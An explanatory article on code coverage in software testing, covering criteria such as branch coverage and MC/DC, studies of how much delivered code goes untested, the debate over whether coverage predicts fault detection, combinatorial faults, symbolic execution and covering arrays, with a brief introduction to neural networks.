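# What code coverage and path testing can establish about neural network behaviour

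## What code coverage measures

Code coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has executed. Programmers use it to find code their tests have missed and to judge when they have tested enough. The rules for the most safety-critical aircraft software require a strict form of it. Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks, keeping the vocabulary and much of the reasoning of ordinary software testing. In both settings, the tests contain only a tiny share of the inputs the system could receive, and people want to draw conclusions about the rest.

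### Tests, oracles and faults

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. A test suite is the set of inputs used. An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a person who reads the output and knows what it should be. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Detecting a crash requires almost no oracle, since hardly any program is supposed to crash. But most industrial testing has no formal specification, according to Barr and colleagues, and a person has to check the outputs. This checking is a bottleneck, because researchers have spent decades automating the choice of test inputs, while judging outputs remains a much less well solved problem.

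A fault is a defect in the program, and a failure is a wrong output that the fault causes on some input. A program can have a fault without showing a failure. Suppose a programmer who means to double a number writes x * x instead of 2 * x. The faulty line runs on both 2 and 3, but the program returns 4 for 2, which is right, and 9 for 3, which is wrong.

### How a tool counts what ran

A coverage tool instruments a program by adding probes, small instructions that each make a record when execution reaches them. The tester runs the test suite on this instrumented copy, and the tool calculates the fraction of items that the suite exercised. A coverage criterion defines what counts as an item. The following function, slightly extended from one in the University of British Columbia course notes *Glass Box Testing*, is enough to show the common criteria. Here x is a number, and a, b and c are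 each true or false.

```
function adjust(x, a, b, c)
    if a or b:
        x = x + 1
    if c:
        x = x - 1
    return x
```

The whole expression after an "if" is a decision, and each true-or-false item inside it is a condition. So the function has two decisions and three conditions, and each decision can be true or false regardless of the other.

A single test with a, b and c all false skips both assignments. It runs four of the six lines, or 67%, counting the function's first line. It produces two of the four decision outcomes, or 50%, because both decisions come out false. It follows one of the four possible paths through the function, or 25%. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which criterion it uses.

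Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) warn in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for aviation engineers, that the probes used to count coverage change the program under test. The probes take up time and memory, and can lead a compiler to arrange the code differently. Testers usually guard against this by running the same tests on the original program and comparing the results. Programs sometimes contain dead code, which no input reaches. Zhu, Hall and May (1997) point out in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given statement is dead, so a tester with 97% statement coverage may not know whether a test is missing or whether no such test could exist.

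### Statements, branches, conditions and paths

The table gives a smallest test suite for each criterion on the function above. Each test lists the values of a, b and c in that order, so TFT means a is true, b is false and c is true. The notation omits x because its value does not affect which code runs.

| Criterion | What the suite must do | A smallest suite | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement coverage | Execute every statement | TFT | 1 |
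| Branch (or decision) coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | TFT, FFF | 2 |
| Condition coverage | Give every condition both values | TFT, FTF | 2 |
| Condition/decision coverage | Satisfy branch and condition coverage together | TTT, FFF | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition changes its decision's outcome by itself | TFT, FTF, FFT | 3 |
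| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of condition values within each decision | TTT, TFF, FTT, FFF | 4 |
| Path coverage | Follow every complete route through the function | TFT, TFF, FFT, FFF | 4 |

The one test for statement coverage runs every assignment, so it never tries the false outcome of any decision. Branch coverage tests both outcomes, but b is false in both of its tests, so the outputs would have been the same if the programmer had forgotten b and written "if a". Condition coverage makes b true once, but "a or b" is true in both of its tests, so neither test skips the first assignment. Combining branch and condition coverage can still miss errors. Hayhurst and colleagues show for this same decision that the tests TT and FF, which satisfy both criteria, give the same results for "a or b", "a", "b" and "a and b".

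MC/DC addresses this by requiring pairs of tests. Between TFT and FFT, a changes, b stays false, and the first decision changes from true to false, so a must have caused the change. FTF and FFT show the same for b, since c also differs between them but isn't in the first decision. The second decision has only one condition, c, which takes both values across the three tests.

The number of cases to cover grows fastest with path coverage, because each additional independent "if" doubles the number of paths. Thirty of them in a row give more than a billion. A loop can make the number of paths unlimited. Zhu and colleagues use the example of a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. The number of times its loop runs depends on the two numbers, so no finite test suite can cover every path. In practice, testers cover a finite selection of paths,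 such as those that run each loop zero times, once, twice and so on up to a fixed count.

### Which criteria imply which

Full branch coverage implies full statement coverage. Meinke (2021), in *Code Coverage and Test Automation*, proves this by drawing the program as a graph whose nodes are blocks of statements and whose edges are the possible transfers of control between them. Execution can only reach a block along an edge, so a suite that covers every reachable edge also covers every reachable block, provided the program has at least one edge. Path coverage implies branch coverage, because every edge that can run lies on some complete path.

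Condition-based criteria form a similar hierarchy. MC/DC implies condition/decision coverage, which by definition implies both branch and condition coverage. Multiple condition coverage usually implies MC/DC, but for some expressions no set of tests can satisfy MC/DC. In "(a and b) or (a and not b)", for example, the value of b never affects the result, so no pair of tests can show b affecting it, as MC/DC requires.

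Path coverage and MC/DC do not imply each other, which may come as a surprise to anyone who thinks of path coverage as the most thorough option. In the table, the suite for path coverage never sets b to true. The suite for MC/DC never follows the route that skips both assignments. Meinke gives the underlying reason: a program can follow the same path for different reasons, and a record of the path leaves the reason out. (Some compilers translate "a or b" into two separate jumps. A tool that counts routes in the compiled code would then find six instead of four.)

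### Linear and exponential numbers of tests

For a decision with n conditions, multiple condition coverage takes 2^n tests. MC/DC in its original form, in which only the condition of interest may change within a pair of tests, takes at least n + 1. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains this minimum with a graph in which each node is a test and each edge joins the pair that demonstrates one condition. The first condition needs two tests, and each further condition can reuse an existing test but needs at least one new test. With n or fewer tests, some of the n edges would have to form a loop. This is impossible because each edge changes a different condition, so following the edges could never lead back to the starting values.

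For a decision with ten conditions, modified condition/decision coverage needs 11 tests, while testing every combination needs 1,024. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a decision with 36 conditions, where running all 2^36 combinations at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years and running 37 tests would take less than half a second. Decisions that long are rare. Chilenski counted about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne systems and found that about 81% had a single condition and two had between 36 and 76.

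Chilenski measures what the smaller suite misses by counting the functions its tests cannot rule out. Two conditions have four combinations of values, and each combination can produce true or false, so there are 16 possible functions of two conditions. The three MC/DC tests for "a or b" fix the result for three combinations and leave the fourth, where both conditions are true, untested. Two functions fit these results: the intended one and "exclusive or", which is false when both conditions are true. One of the 15 wrong functions therefore goes undetected. In general, n + 1 tests leave 2^(2^n − n − 1) candidates out of 2^(2^n), and only the full set of 2^n tests narrows them to one. The remaining share is small, at 16 candidates out of 256 for three conditions. However, the calculation treats all wrong functions as equally likely, and real mistakes are probably not spread so evenly, since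 writing one kind of "or" for the other is a typical human error.

A looser version, masking MC/DC, allows other conditions to change within a pair as long as those changes cannot affect the outcome. In theory it can need as few as 2√n tests, rounded up, for n conditions, which means 18 tests instead of 77 for 76 conditions. Chilenski found that it detected errors nearly as well as the original form and recommended it as the standard.

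### What follows from high or low coverage

Meinke argues for measuring coverage because tests cannot reveal a mistake in code they never execute. Low coverage therefore means that much of the code has not been tested. That code may be correct, but the test suite provides no evidence about it.

A gap in coverage sometimes leads directly to a fault. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a requirement "a and (b xor c)", where "xor" is exclusive or, which a programmer has mistyped as "b and (b xor c)". The faulty program gives the right output on all four tests in the suite, but the tests don't achieve MC/DC, although they would on the correct program. In two of them b is false, so the "and" yields false whatever the bracket contains, and those tests show nothing about the "xor". The other two are not enough on their own. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should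 notice the wrong letter.

High coverage shows only that the code ran. In the doubling example, one test with the input 2 gives full coverage and a correct output, but the fault is still there. In the 1970s Goodenough and Gerhart hoped for a criterion so strong that any program passing a suite that met it would have to be correct. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon showed that no computable criterion could meet the pair's requirements. Zhu and colleagues write that the exact relationship between a criterion and the reliability of software that satisfies it "remains unclear", and Meinke still called the link between coverage and reliability unclear in 2021. It is reasonable to expect a suite with higher coverage to find more faults, other things being equal, but this doesn't follow from the definition of coverage.

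Coverage probes record which code a test runs, but not whether the test checks the result. The four calls that give full path coverage in *Glass Box Testing* contain no such check, so coverage would still be 100% if "x + 1" in the function above were changed to "x + 100". Hayhurst and colleagues quote official aviation guidance that counts code as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirement it implements. Ordinary coverage tools don't require this comparison, so how informative a coverage report is depends on the checks in the test suite.

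### Neural networks

A neural network is a program in which people write the overall structure and a training procedure sets the numbers that determine what it does. It consists of layers of simple computing units called neurons. In the basic design, each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A common choice of function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of zero has activation 1 when it receives 1 and 1, and activation 0 when it receives 1 and 3. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last produces the answer, such as a score for each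 kind of object the photograph might show. The weights usually start out random. Training repeatedly runs the network on many examples, measures how far its answers are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The largest networks have many billions of weights.

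## How much delivered software goes untested, and what full coverage misses

Programmers often deliver ordinary software with a good deal of code that no test has run. Robert Glass, a software engineer, gave much-repeated figures for this in a magazine column, *Frequently Forgotten Fundamental Facts about Software Engineering* (2001). He wrote that when programmers think they have tested a program thoroughly, their tests have often run just 55 to 60% of its "logic paths". He added that coverage tools can raise this to roughly 85 to 90%, but he thought 100% was nearly impossible.

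Glass added that even 100% coverage would not be enough. By his account, roughly 35% of software defects come from missing logic paths, meaning code that the programmer should have written and didn't. Another 40% appear only when a program executes a unique combination of logic paths. He concluded that full coverage could detect only the remaining 25%. It may miss some of those, since a faulty line can run without causing a failure. A test suite with full coverage may also catch some of the other 75% if it happens to include the right tests, but full coverage doesn't require them.

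### Branches or paths

Glass returned to these claims in his book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), but worded the first one differently. There he gives 55 to 60% branch coverage as the best that software usually gets.

The change from "logic paths" to "branch" matters a great deal if a path is a complete route through the program. A function with 20 independent "if" statements in a row has 40 branches and 1,048,576 paths. Any single test takes 20 of the branches, which is 50% branch coverage, and a second test that reverses every decision brings coverage to 100%. Those two tests follow only two of the paths, and reaching 55% of the paths would take over 576,000 tests. If the program has an unbounded loop, a percentage of paths is meaningless.

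So the book's wording is almost certainly right. It also fits the claim about combinations better, because a single run can combine several branches but follows only one complete route.

The looser wording has still spread. Ganssle (2004) wrote in *Embedded Muse 96*, a newsletter for programmers of embedded devices, that 40 to 45% of the logic paths have generally never been tested when a programmer calls a project done. If Glass's figure is for branches, close to 100% of the complete paths in any sizeable program are untested.

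### Where the percentages come from

Glass introduces the column as a list of what he considers to be facts and gives no source for any of these numbers. The obvious place to look for the defect percentages is his study from twenty years earlier, *Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981), which examined errors that had escaped early detection and surfaced only once the software was in operation. He took 100 errors from each of two software systems for military aircraft. Project A had about half a million instructions and 150 programmers at its peak, and project B had about 100,000 instructions and 30 programmers.

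For each error he read the handwritten problem report, which described the symptom, the cause and the correction. He created categories as he read instead of using existing classification schemes, and he allowed an error to count in more than one category. The table lists every category with more than ten errors.

| Category | Project A | Project B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omitted logic | 36 | 24 | 60 |
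| Failure to reset data | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Regression (a correction caused a new error) | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong documentation, correct software | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Inadequate requirements | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Error in a temporary patch | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Wrong comment in the code | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| "If" statement too simple | 9 | 2 | 11 |

Omitted logic accounts for 60 of the 200 errors, or 30%. The true share could be higher, because Glass notes that failures to reset or initialise data and overly simple "if" statements are almost always omitted logic too. Including them would bring the total to 99 errors, or about half, if no error was counted in more than one of these categories. If we instead exclude the 27 errors in documentation and comments, which are not faults in the program, omitted logic accounts for 60 out of 173, or 35%, assuming those 27 don't overlap with each other or with omitted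 logic. This matches the later figure, but Glass doesn't describe such a calculation, and the match may be a coincidence.

The column applies the 35% to software defects in general, but the study is about persistent errors, which are those that survive testing. Missing logic probably makes up a larger share of these than of all errors, because a test that runs wrong code at least has a chance of exposing it.

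The 40% figure for combinations has no counterpart in the 1981 study, which has no category for faults that need a combination of paths. The closest is perhaps timing errors that lose data, with six cases. It is also hard to see how Glass could have separated combination faults from omitted logic, because one of his examples fits both groups. He illustrates omitted logic with a variable that changes on path X and that the program should reset before it enters path Y. The missing reset is omitted logic, but it causes trouble only when X runs before Y, so the fault also needs a combination of paths.

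Glass did not measure coverage in 1981 either, so the study does not support the 55 to 60% figure. It does reasonably support the idea that missing logic is a large class of fault in delivered software. The 40% figure, and the 25% that Glass gets by subtraction, are best treated as rules of thumb.

### Why coverage cannot reveal missing code

The claim about missing logic doesn't depend on the exact percentage. In an example adapted from *TotT* (2008), a post on Google's testing blog, a function that saves a file returns success, a fatal error, or a recoverable error.

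```
result = save_file()
if result == FATAL:
    stop()
else:
    tell_user("Saved")
```

The programmer forgot about the recoverable error. Two tests, one with a fatal error and one with success, run every statement, take both branches and follow both paths. They also satisfy MC/DC, since the decision has only one condition. A third test with a recoverable error would expose the fault, because the program would report a file as saved when it wasn't. But this test follows the same path as the successful one and adds no coverage, so, as Google points out, it looks redundant. Someone who kept only the tests that increase coverage would delete the only one that finds the fault.

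Every criterion in the previous section takes its list of items to cover from the existing code. If a programmer writes "if a" where the problem calls for "if a and b", MC/DC requires tests that show the effect of a, but not of b, because b isn't in the code. Glass's category of overly simple "if" statements consists of mistakes like this.

*Software Negligence and Testing Coverage* (Kaner, 1996) gives examples at a larger scale. A program may have no code for a type of data that its author never expected, so it can crash on that data even after a tester has covered every line. A Windows program may fail only with a particular printer driver, which is part of the operating system, so the tester needs to know whether the printing code has run with that driver. Kaner objects to the phrase "complete coverage" because a test suite can be complete only relative to some list of things to test.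 He names 101 lists that testers could use, including lines of code.

To find missing logic, a tester needs to learn what the program should do from a source other than its code. In the file example, anyone working from the description of what the save function returns would write three tests. In 1981, Glass similarly recommended having colleagues review the design and code, reading the program carefully, and basing test cases on thorough specifications.

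### Measured coverage

Industry measurements fit Glass's coverage figures better than his defect figures. *Coverage Measurement Experience During Function Test* (Piwowarski, Ohba and Caruso, 1993) describes two decades of experience at IBM. Its engineers once believed that 99% statement coverage and 95% branch coverage were generally achievable, but they abandoned that belief after measuring a new operating system in the early 1970s.

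The 1993 figures come from function testing, in which a group other than the programmers usually checks a product against its written specification. Testers who measured their coverage for the first time found it was between 50 and 60%, though some had estimated 90% or more. Once they had coverage reports, they improved their tests and reached 70 to 80%, but found it hard to go further. Some of the remaining code needed special hardware or very unusual conditions, and some could never run, such as checks for "impossible" errors that programmers had left in as a precaution.

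This is close to Glass's description of people who overrate their own tests. However, IBM's conclusions concern statement coverage, which is usually higher than branch coverage for the same tests, so the branch figures may have been below Glass's range. The 70 to 80% that testers reached with tools is also lower than his 85 to 90%. Kaner cites a 1992 book by Grady, in a Hewlett-Packard series, as saying that 80 to 85% is reasonably achievable, which falls between those two ranges.

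Piwowarski and colleagues derive a formula that shows why coverage grows more slowly as tests are added. Suppose a program has N blocks of code and each test runs p of them at random. Once the suite has covered n blocks, the next test adds p(N − n)/N new ones on average. Coverage after x tests is then roughly 1 − e^(−px/N). If each test runs a tenth of the program, 10 tests cover about 63%, 20 tests 86% and 30 tests 95%. Coverage from a real suite will tend to level off sooner, because some blocks run in almost every test and others need conditions that hardly ever occur.

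The IBM team also followed one project, a part of an operating system with 780,000 lines of code. Over four periods, statement coverage rose from 64% to 69%, while the number of tests the team reran regularly grew from 420 to 1,460. They found 100 errors in the first period and 240 in the other three. In the last period, which was twice as long as the others, they found 80 errors even though coverage stayed at 69%. Running the same code again under new conditions was therefore worthwhile, although it didn't raise coverage.

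Piwowarski and colleagues report from earlier IBM projects that users sometimes found more errors in the parts of an operating system with higher coverage. How heavily people used the system predicted the time between failures better than coverage did. The team still argues that raising coverage pays for itself. In their model, a ten-point increase in coverage lets function testing remove 70% of the errors present when it begins, instead of 60%, which leaves a quarter fewer errors in the shipped product. They calculated this reduction from an assumed pattern of errors and did not observe it in a shipped product.

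More recent measurements vary widely. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) measured how much of five large open-source Java projects the developers' own tests covered.

| Project | Purpose | Tests | Statement coverage | Branch coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apache POI | Handling Microsoft documents | 1,415 | 67% | 60% |
| Closure Compiler | Optimising JavaScript | 7,947 | 76% | 77% |
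| HSQLDB | Database | 628 | 27% | 17% |
| JFreeChart | Drawing charts | 1,764 | 54% | 45% |
| Joda Time | Dates and times | 3,857 | 91% | 82% |

The five projects' average branch coverage is 56%, which is within Glass's range, but only one of the projects is within it individually. Their coverage varies from 17 to 82%, so a typical figure is a poor guide to any particular program. These projects had unusually large test suites, because Inozemtseva and Holmes looked for projects with around 1,000 tests and had trouble finding them. They cite a survey by Gopinath and colleagues in which only 729 of 1,254 open-source Java projects had any tests.

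Even in the code they reach, tests run some paths far more often than others. The Shape of Code's *one code path dominates method execution* (2025) discusses a study of programs running under their own 14,177 tests. Within a single method (a named block of code that other code can call), the most common path often ran many more times than all the others. The researchers didn't count the paths that never ran, so path coverage can't be calculated from their data. But a method can count as covered even when nearly all of its test runs followed one path.

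### Whether higher coverage predicts fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes asked whether test suites with higher coverage detect more faults or merely contain more tests. Since nobody knows all the real faults in a large program, they used mutation testing, in which a tool makes thousands of copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a reversed condition. A suite kills a mutant if any of its tests fails on it, and the share of mutants killed estimates how well the suite finds faults.

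They built 31,000 test suites by drawing at random from the five projects' own tests. For each project they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the project had enough. This let them compare suites with different coverage but the same number of tests. They measured how closely coverage and effectiveness agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when both rank the suites in the same order and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

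When suite size was ignored, the correlation (τ) between coverage and the share of mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95. Holding size constant lowered it in every project. For Apache POI it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the kind of coverage. For Joda Time it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero.

The drop was generally larger on a second score, which counts only mutants in code that the suite runs. This score better measures how thoroughly a suite tests the code it reaches, because a suite that runs more code will almost inevitably kill more mutants in total. In HSQLDB the correlation was negative (−0.35) even before controlling for suite size, so suites that ran more code tended to kill a smaller share of the mutants in that code.

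Statement coverage, branch coverage and a stricter measure similar to MC/DC ranked the test suites in almost the same order. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but a poor target. They added that the MC/DC requirement for the most critical aircraft software may raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

That conclusion calls for caution, because the experiment can't show what a project would gain by covering code that its developers' tests don't reach. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Identifying them by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers assumed that any mutant the project's full suite missed was of this kind, and excluded it. But a suite can't kill a mutant in code it never runs, so this also excluded any mutants in the code those tests don't reach.

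The HSQLDB data also look odd, because the full suite runs 27% of the statements but kills 99.6% of the mutants. That would be impossible if the tool had spread the mutants evenly through the code. Few of the random suites reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies of small programs had found the benefit concentrated there. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge this last point, but reply that a benefit that begins at 90% coverage would not help most developers.

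At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They argued that developers seldom choose between many suites for one program, and usually want to know whether the one they have is any good. So they compared different projects, using each project's existing tests. Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed better than branch or path coverage did, and adding the number of tests to the model didn't improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes question the finding about test numbers, because coverage and suite size are so closely related that adding one to a model that already includes the other may make little difference.

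Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* that the same problem affects the practice of holding size constant. Holmes is a co-author, so the paper includes people from both sides of the 2014 disagreement. If size completely determined coverage, fixing the size would also fix the coverage, leaving no variation to correlate with anything. The real relationship is looser, but the correlation still has to shrink when size is fixed. A smaller correlation therefore doesn't show that size explained the original one.

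They also argue that random suites of a fixed size don't resemble the suites developers write. Developers write a test to exercise a new feature or reproduce a bug, not to reach a set number of tests, and they may strengthen an existing test instead of adding one, which improves the suite without changing its size.

Another objection applies to studies of single, real faults, where a suite either detects the fault or doesn't. An ordinary correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous score can't reach 1. If the score follows a bell curve, the maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 90% do. In one case that Chen and colleagues examine, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect the fault. A suite made of a random tenth of the tests has about a 9% chance (0.9^23) of missing all 23. So about 91% of such suites detect the fault, and even a perfect relationship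 would produce a correlation of only about 0.56. This undermines a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which found only weak correlations between mutation scores and real fault detection after controlling for suite size. It doesn't directly affect the 2014 experiment, which measured effectiveness across many mutants, as the percentage detected.

Chen and colleagues then built test suites for 231 real faults in Java programs, adding a test only when it increased coverage. Suites with higher coverage were more likely to detect the fault, but they were also larger. Both sides therefore agree that coverage and fault detection tend to rise together, but disagree about how much of the improvement in detection is due to coverage itself. This disagreement matters to a manager deciding whether to require higher coverage, since developers can meet the requirement with tests that run code and check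 very little. It matters less to someone who only wants a rough idea of whether an existing suite is weak.

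## Faults that appear only when conditions combine

A program can pass tests that run all of its code and still fail when two conditions hold at the same time. In the following function, x is a number, and a and b are each true or false.

```
function adjust2(x, a, b)
    y = 1
    if a:
        y = 0
    if b:
        x = x / y
    return x
```

A test with a true and b false sets y to 0 but never divides. A test with a false and b true leaves y at 1 and divides by it. Together they run every statement and take both branches of each decision. They even satisfy MC/DC, since each decision has only one condition. Both tests pass, but the program divides by zero when a and b are both true.

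Path coverage would expose this fault, because one of the four paths takes both true branches. *Structural Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, has a less artificial example, a function from a small compiler that finds an item in a list and moves it to the front. Moving the item requires a pointer to the preceding one, which the programmer forgot to set before the loop. If the item is third or later, an earlier pass through the loop has already set the pointer, and if it is first, the function doesn't need one. So the function fails only when the item is second. Tests with an empty list, a missing item, the first item and the third item cover every branch and miss the fault.

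### One path, many values

Tests can also follow every path and still miss a fault. Suppose the line "y = 0" in the function above were "y = x - 3". Four tests that all use x = 10 can follow all four paths without crashing, and the one with a and b both true divides 10 by 7. With x = 3, the same path divides by zero. If x is a 32-bit integer, only one of its about 4.3 billion possible values makes the program crash.

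A wrong value can also produce a wrong answer without a crash. In another example from *Structural Testing*, a program converts two hexadecimal digits into a number by multiplying the first by 16 and adding the second, but the programmer typed 6 instead of 16. The inputs 0D and 1D follow the same path, but 0D still gives the correct answer, 13, while 1D gives 19 instead of 29.

### How fast paths multiply

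A program with n independent two-way decisions in sequence has 2^n paths. Sixty such decisions give about 10^18 paths, which would take over 36,000 years to test at a million tests per second. A single loop that contains one such decision and can run from 0 to 20 times has more than two million paths, and if the number of passes has no limit, it has infinitely many.

Some of the paths in such a count are infeasible, meaning that no input follows them. *Structural Testing* gives the example of a program that sets a to 0 if a is below 0, and then sets a to 10 if a is above 10. The two decisions give four paths, but no input can take both true branches, because a number that has just been set to 0 isn't above 10. This is obvious when the two decisions are next to each other, but much less obvious when other code separates them. Someone who requires full path coverage has to explain every path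 that the tests leave out. *Structural Testing* describes this as a bigger obstacle than the number of tests, and concludes that strict path criteria are seldom worth the effort.

Basis path coverage is a compromise that needs fewer tests than covering every path. CodeGuru's *Definitions and Benefits of Path, Branch, and Statement Coverage* (2007), an article for programmers, explains the usual method, which is to pick any path as a baseline and then reverse one decision at a time. This takes n + 1 tests for n two-way decisions in sequence. In the article's example, it finds a fault that full branch coverage misses. The article treats all baselines as equally valid, but the choice matters in the division example. If a and b are both true in the baseline, the first test finds the division by zero. If both are false, the other two tests each make only one of them true, so the suite misses the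 fault.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution examines all the inputs that follow a path together, instead of trying them one at a time. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the analysis tool gives each input a symbol instead of a value. The tool then steps through the program and records each variable as a formula in those symbols. At every decision it splits into two copies, one for each outcome, and each copy adds the condition for its branch to a list called the path constraints. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, then checks whether any input could follow the path and violate a given property.

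For the version of the function with "y = x - 3", the property is that y must not be 0 when the program divides by it.

| Path constraints | y as a formula | Can the program divide by zero? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a false, b false | 1 | No, it never divides |
| a true, b false | x − 3 | No, it never divides |
| a false, b true | 1 | No, 1 is never 0 |
| a true, b true | x − 3 | Yes, when x = 3 |

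On the last path, the solver solves x − 3 = 0 and returns 3. Random testing would be very unlikely to find this value. On the path that divides without a fault, the analysis proves that no value of x causes one. The solver can also rule out many infeasible paths. In the example with the limits 0 and 10, it finds that "0 is above 10" can't be true, so the tool drops that path.

Baldoni and colleagues report that Microsoft has run tools based on this technique around the clock since 2008. During the development of Windows 7, these tools found nearly 30% of the bugs that the company discovered by file fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically altered files. Other methods had missed the bugs that these tools found.

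However, Baldoni and colleagues say that exploring every path is unlikely to work beyond small applications. The tool may split at every decision, so the number of paths can grow exponentially, as in path testing. If a loop's condition depends on the input, the tool may go on splitting forever. Stopping after a fixed number of passes avoids this but can miss a fault that needs one more pass. The tool can also merge copies. After the first decision in the example, it could continue with the single formula "y is x − 3 if a is true, and 1 otherwise". This leaves fewer paths but gives the solver harder formulas.

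Solvers can also fail on formulas that multiply unknown quantities together or use functions such as sines and logarithms. Programs also call outside code that the tool can't analyse, and use memory addresses that depend on the input. A common workaround is to run the program on an actual input, record the conditions along the way, reverse one of them and solve for a new input. This handles outside code better, but it can miss paths, and the new input doesn't always follow the path the tool predicted. Baldoni and colleagues cite one study in which the new input left the predicted path more than 60% of the time. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a more recent survey, still describes path explosion and the difficulty of solving constraints as the most pressing problems.

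Symbolic execution also requires a definition of what counts as an error. Division by zero is easy to define for any program, but to find the 6 that should be a 16, the tool would need a separate statement of what the conversion should produce.

### How many conditions real failures need

If most failures depend on only a few inputs, testers can try every combination of a few inputs and ignore larger combinations. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to investigate this in 1999. They read reports of real failures and counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each one. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a medical device whose failure required two conditions, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow of less than 2.2 litres per minute.

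*An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) examined 194 bug reports from the Mozilla web browser and 171 from the Apache web server. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) added 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and compared these with 15 years of medical device recalls. Only 109 of the 342 software recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, combines these results with two later studies of network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance module, TCAS. For each number of conditions, the table gives the percentage of failures that this many or fewer were enough to trigger.

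| System | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

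In the five systems with naturally occurring faults, between 32% and 83% of failures needed at least two conditions. Glass's 40% for combination faults is within that range, although he counted logic paths instead of input conditions. The TCAS figures are weaker evidence about real mistakes, because researchers planted those faults.

No failure in the table needed more than six conditions. The NIST guide suggests this may be because programmers seldom write complicated decisions. In Chilenski's data on airborne software, which the guide reuses, 74% of the 7,685 expressions in "if" and "while" statements contain one variable and 99% contain four or fewer. But failures generally need more conditions than a single expression contains. In the division example, each decision has one condition, and the fault occurs only when both conditions hold.

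Serious failures can have simple triggers. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo mention the USS Yorktown, a US Navy ship. A zero in one database field caused a division by zero, which crashed the ship's network and disabled the ship.

The percentages could be wrong in either direction. Kuhn and Reilly point out that the reports don't show how thoroughly anyone had tested the software, so people may have found mostly the easier bugs. A fault that needs ten conditions might exist for years without anyone reporting it. On the other hand, reports about the server often listed many configuration settings when perhaps only one or two mattered, which would make the count of conditions too high.

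Under what NIST calls the interaction rule, one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says there is no guarantee of finding every defect, but that in several studies, tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. These results partly answer the worry about unreported bugs, but only for systems small enough to test exhaustively.

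### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t parameters at least once. The tests below do this for any two of three switches.

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off, so four tests cover every pair of settings, while exhaustive testing takes eight. If a and b in the division example were two of these switches, one of the tests would have both on and would expose the fault, whatever the code looked like.

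The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten on/off options have 1,024 possible settings, but the NIST guide gives a covering array of 13 tests that includes every three-way combination. There are 120 ways to choose three options out of ten, and each set of three has eight combinations of values, so the array has to cover 960 combinations. Each test covers 120, one for each set of three, so at least eight tests are needed. The array uses 13 because some combinations appear in more than one test. For 34 on/off options, which have about 17 billion possible settings, 33 tests cover every three-way combination.

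The array does not cover all four-way combinations. Any four options have 16 combinations of values, and 13 tests can include at most 13 of them, so at least three are always missing. The tests would not detect a failure that depends on one of the missing combinations.

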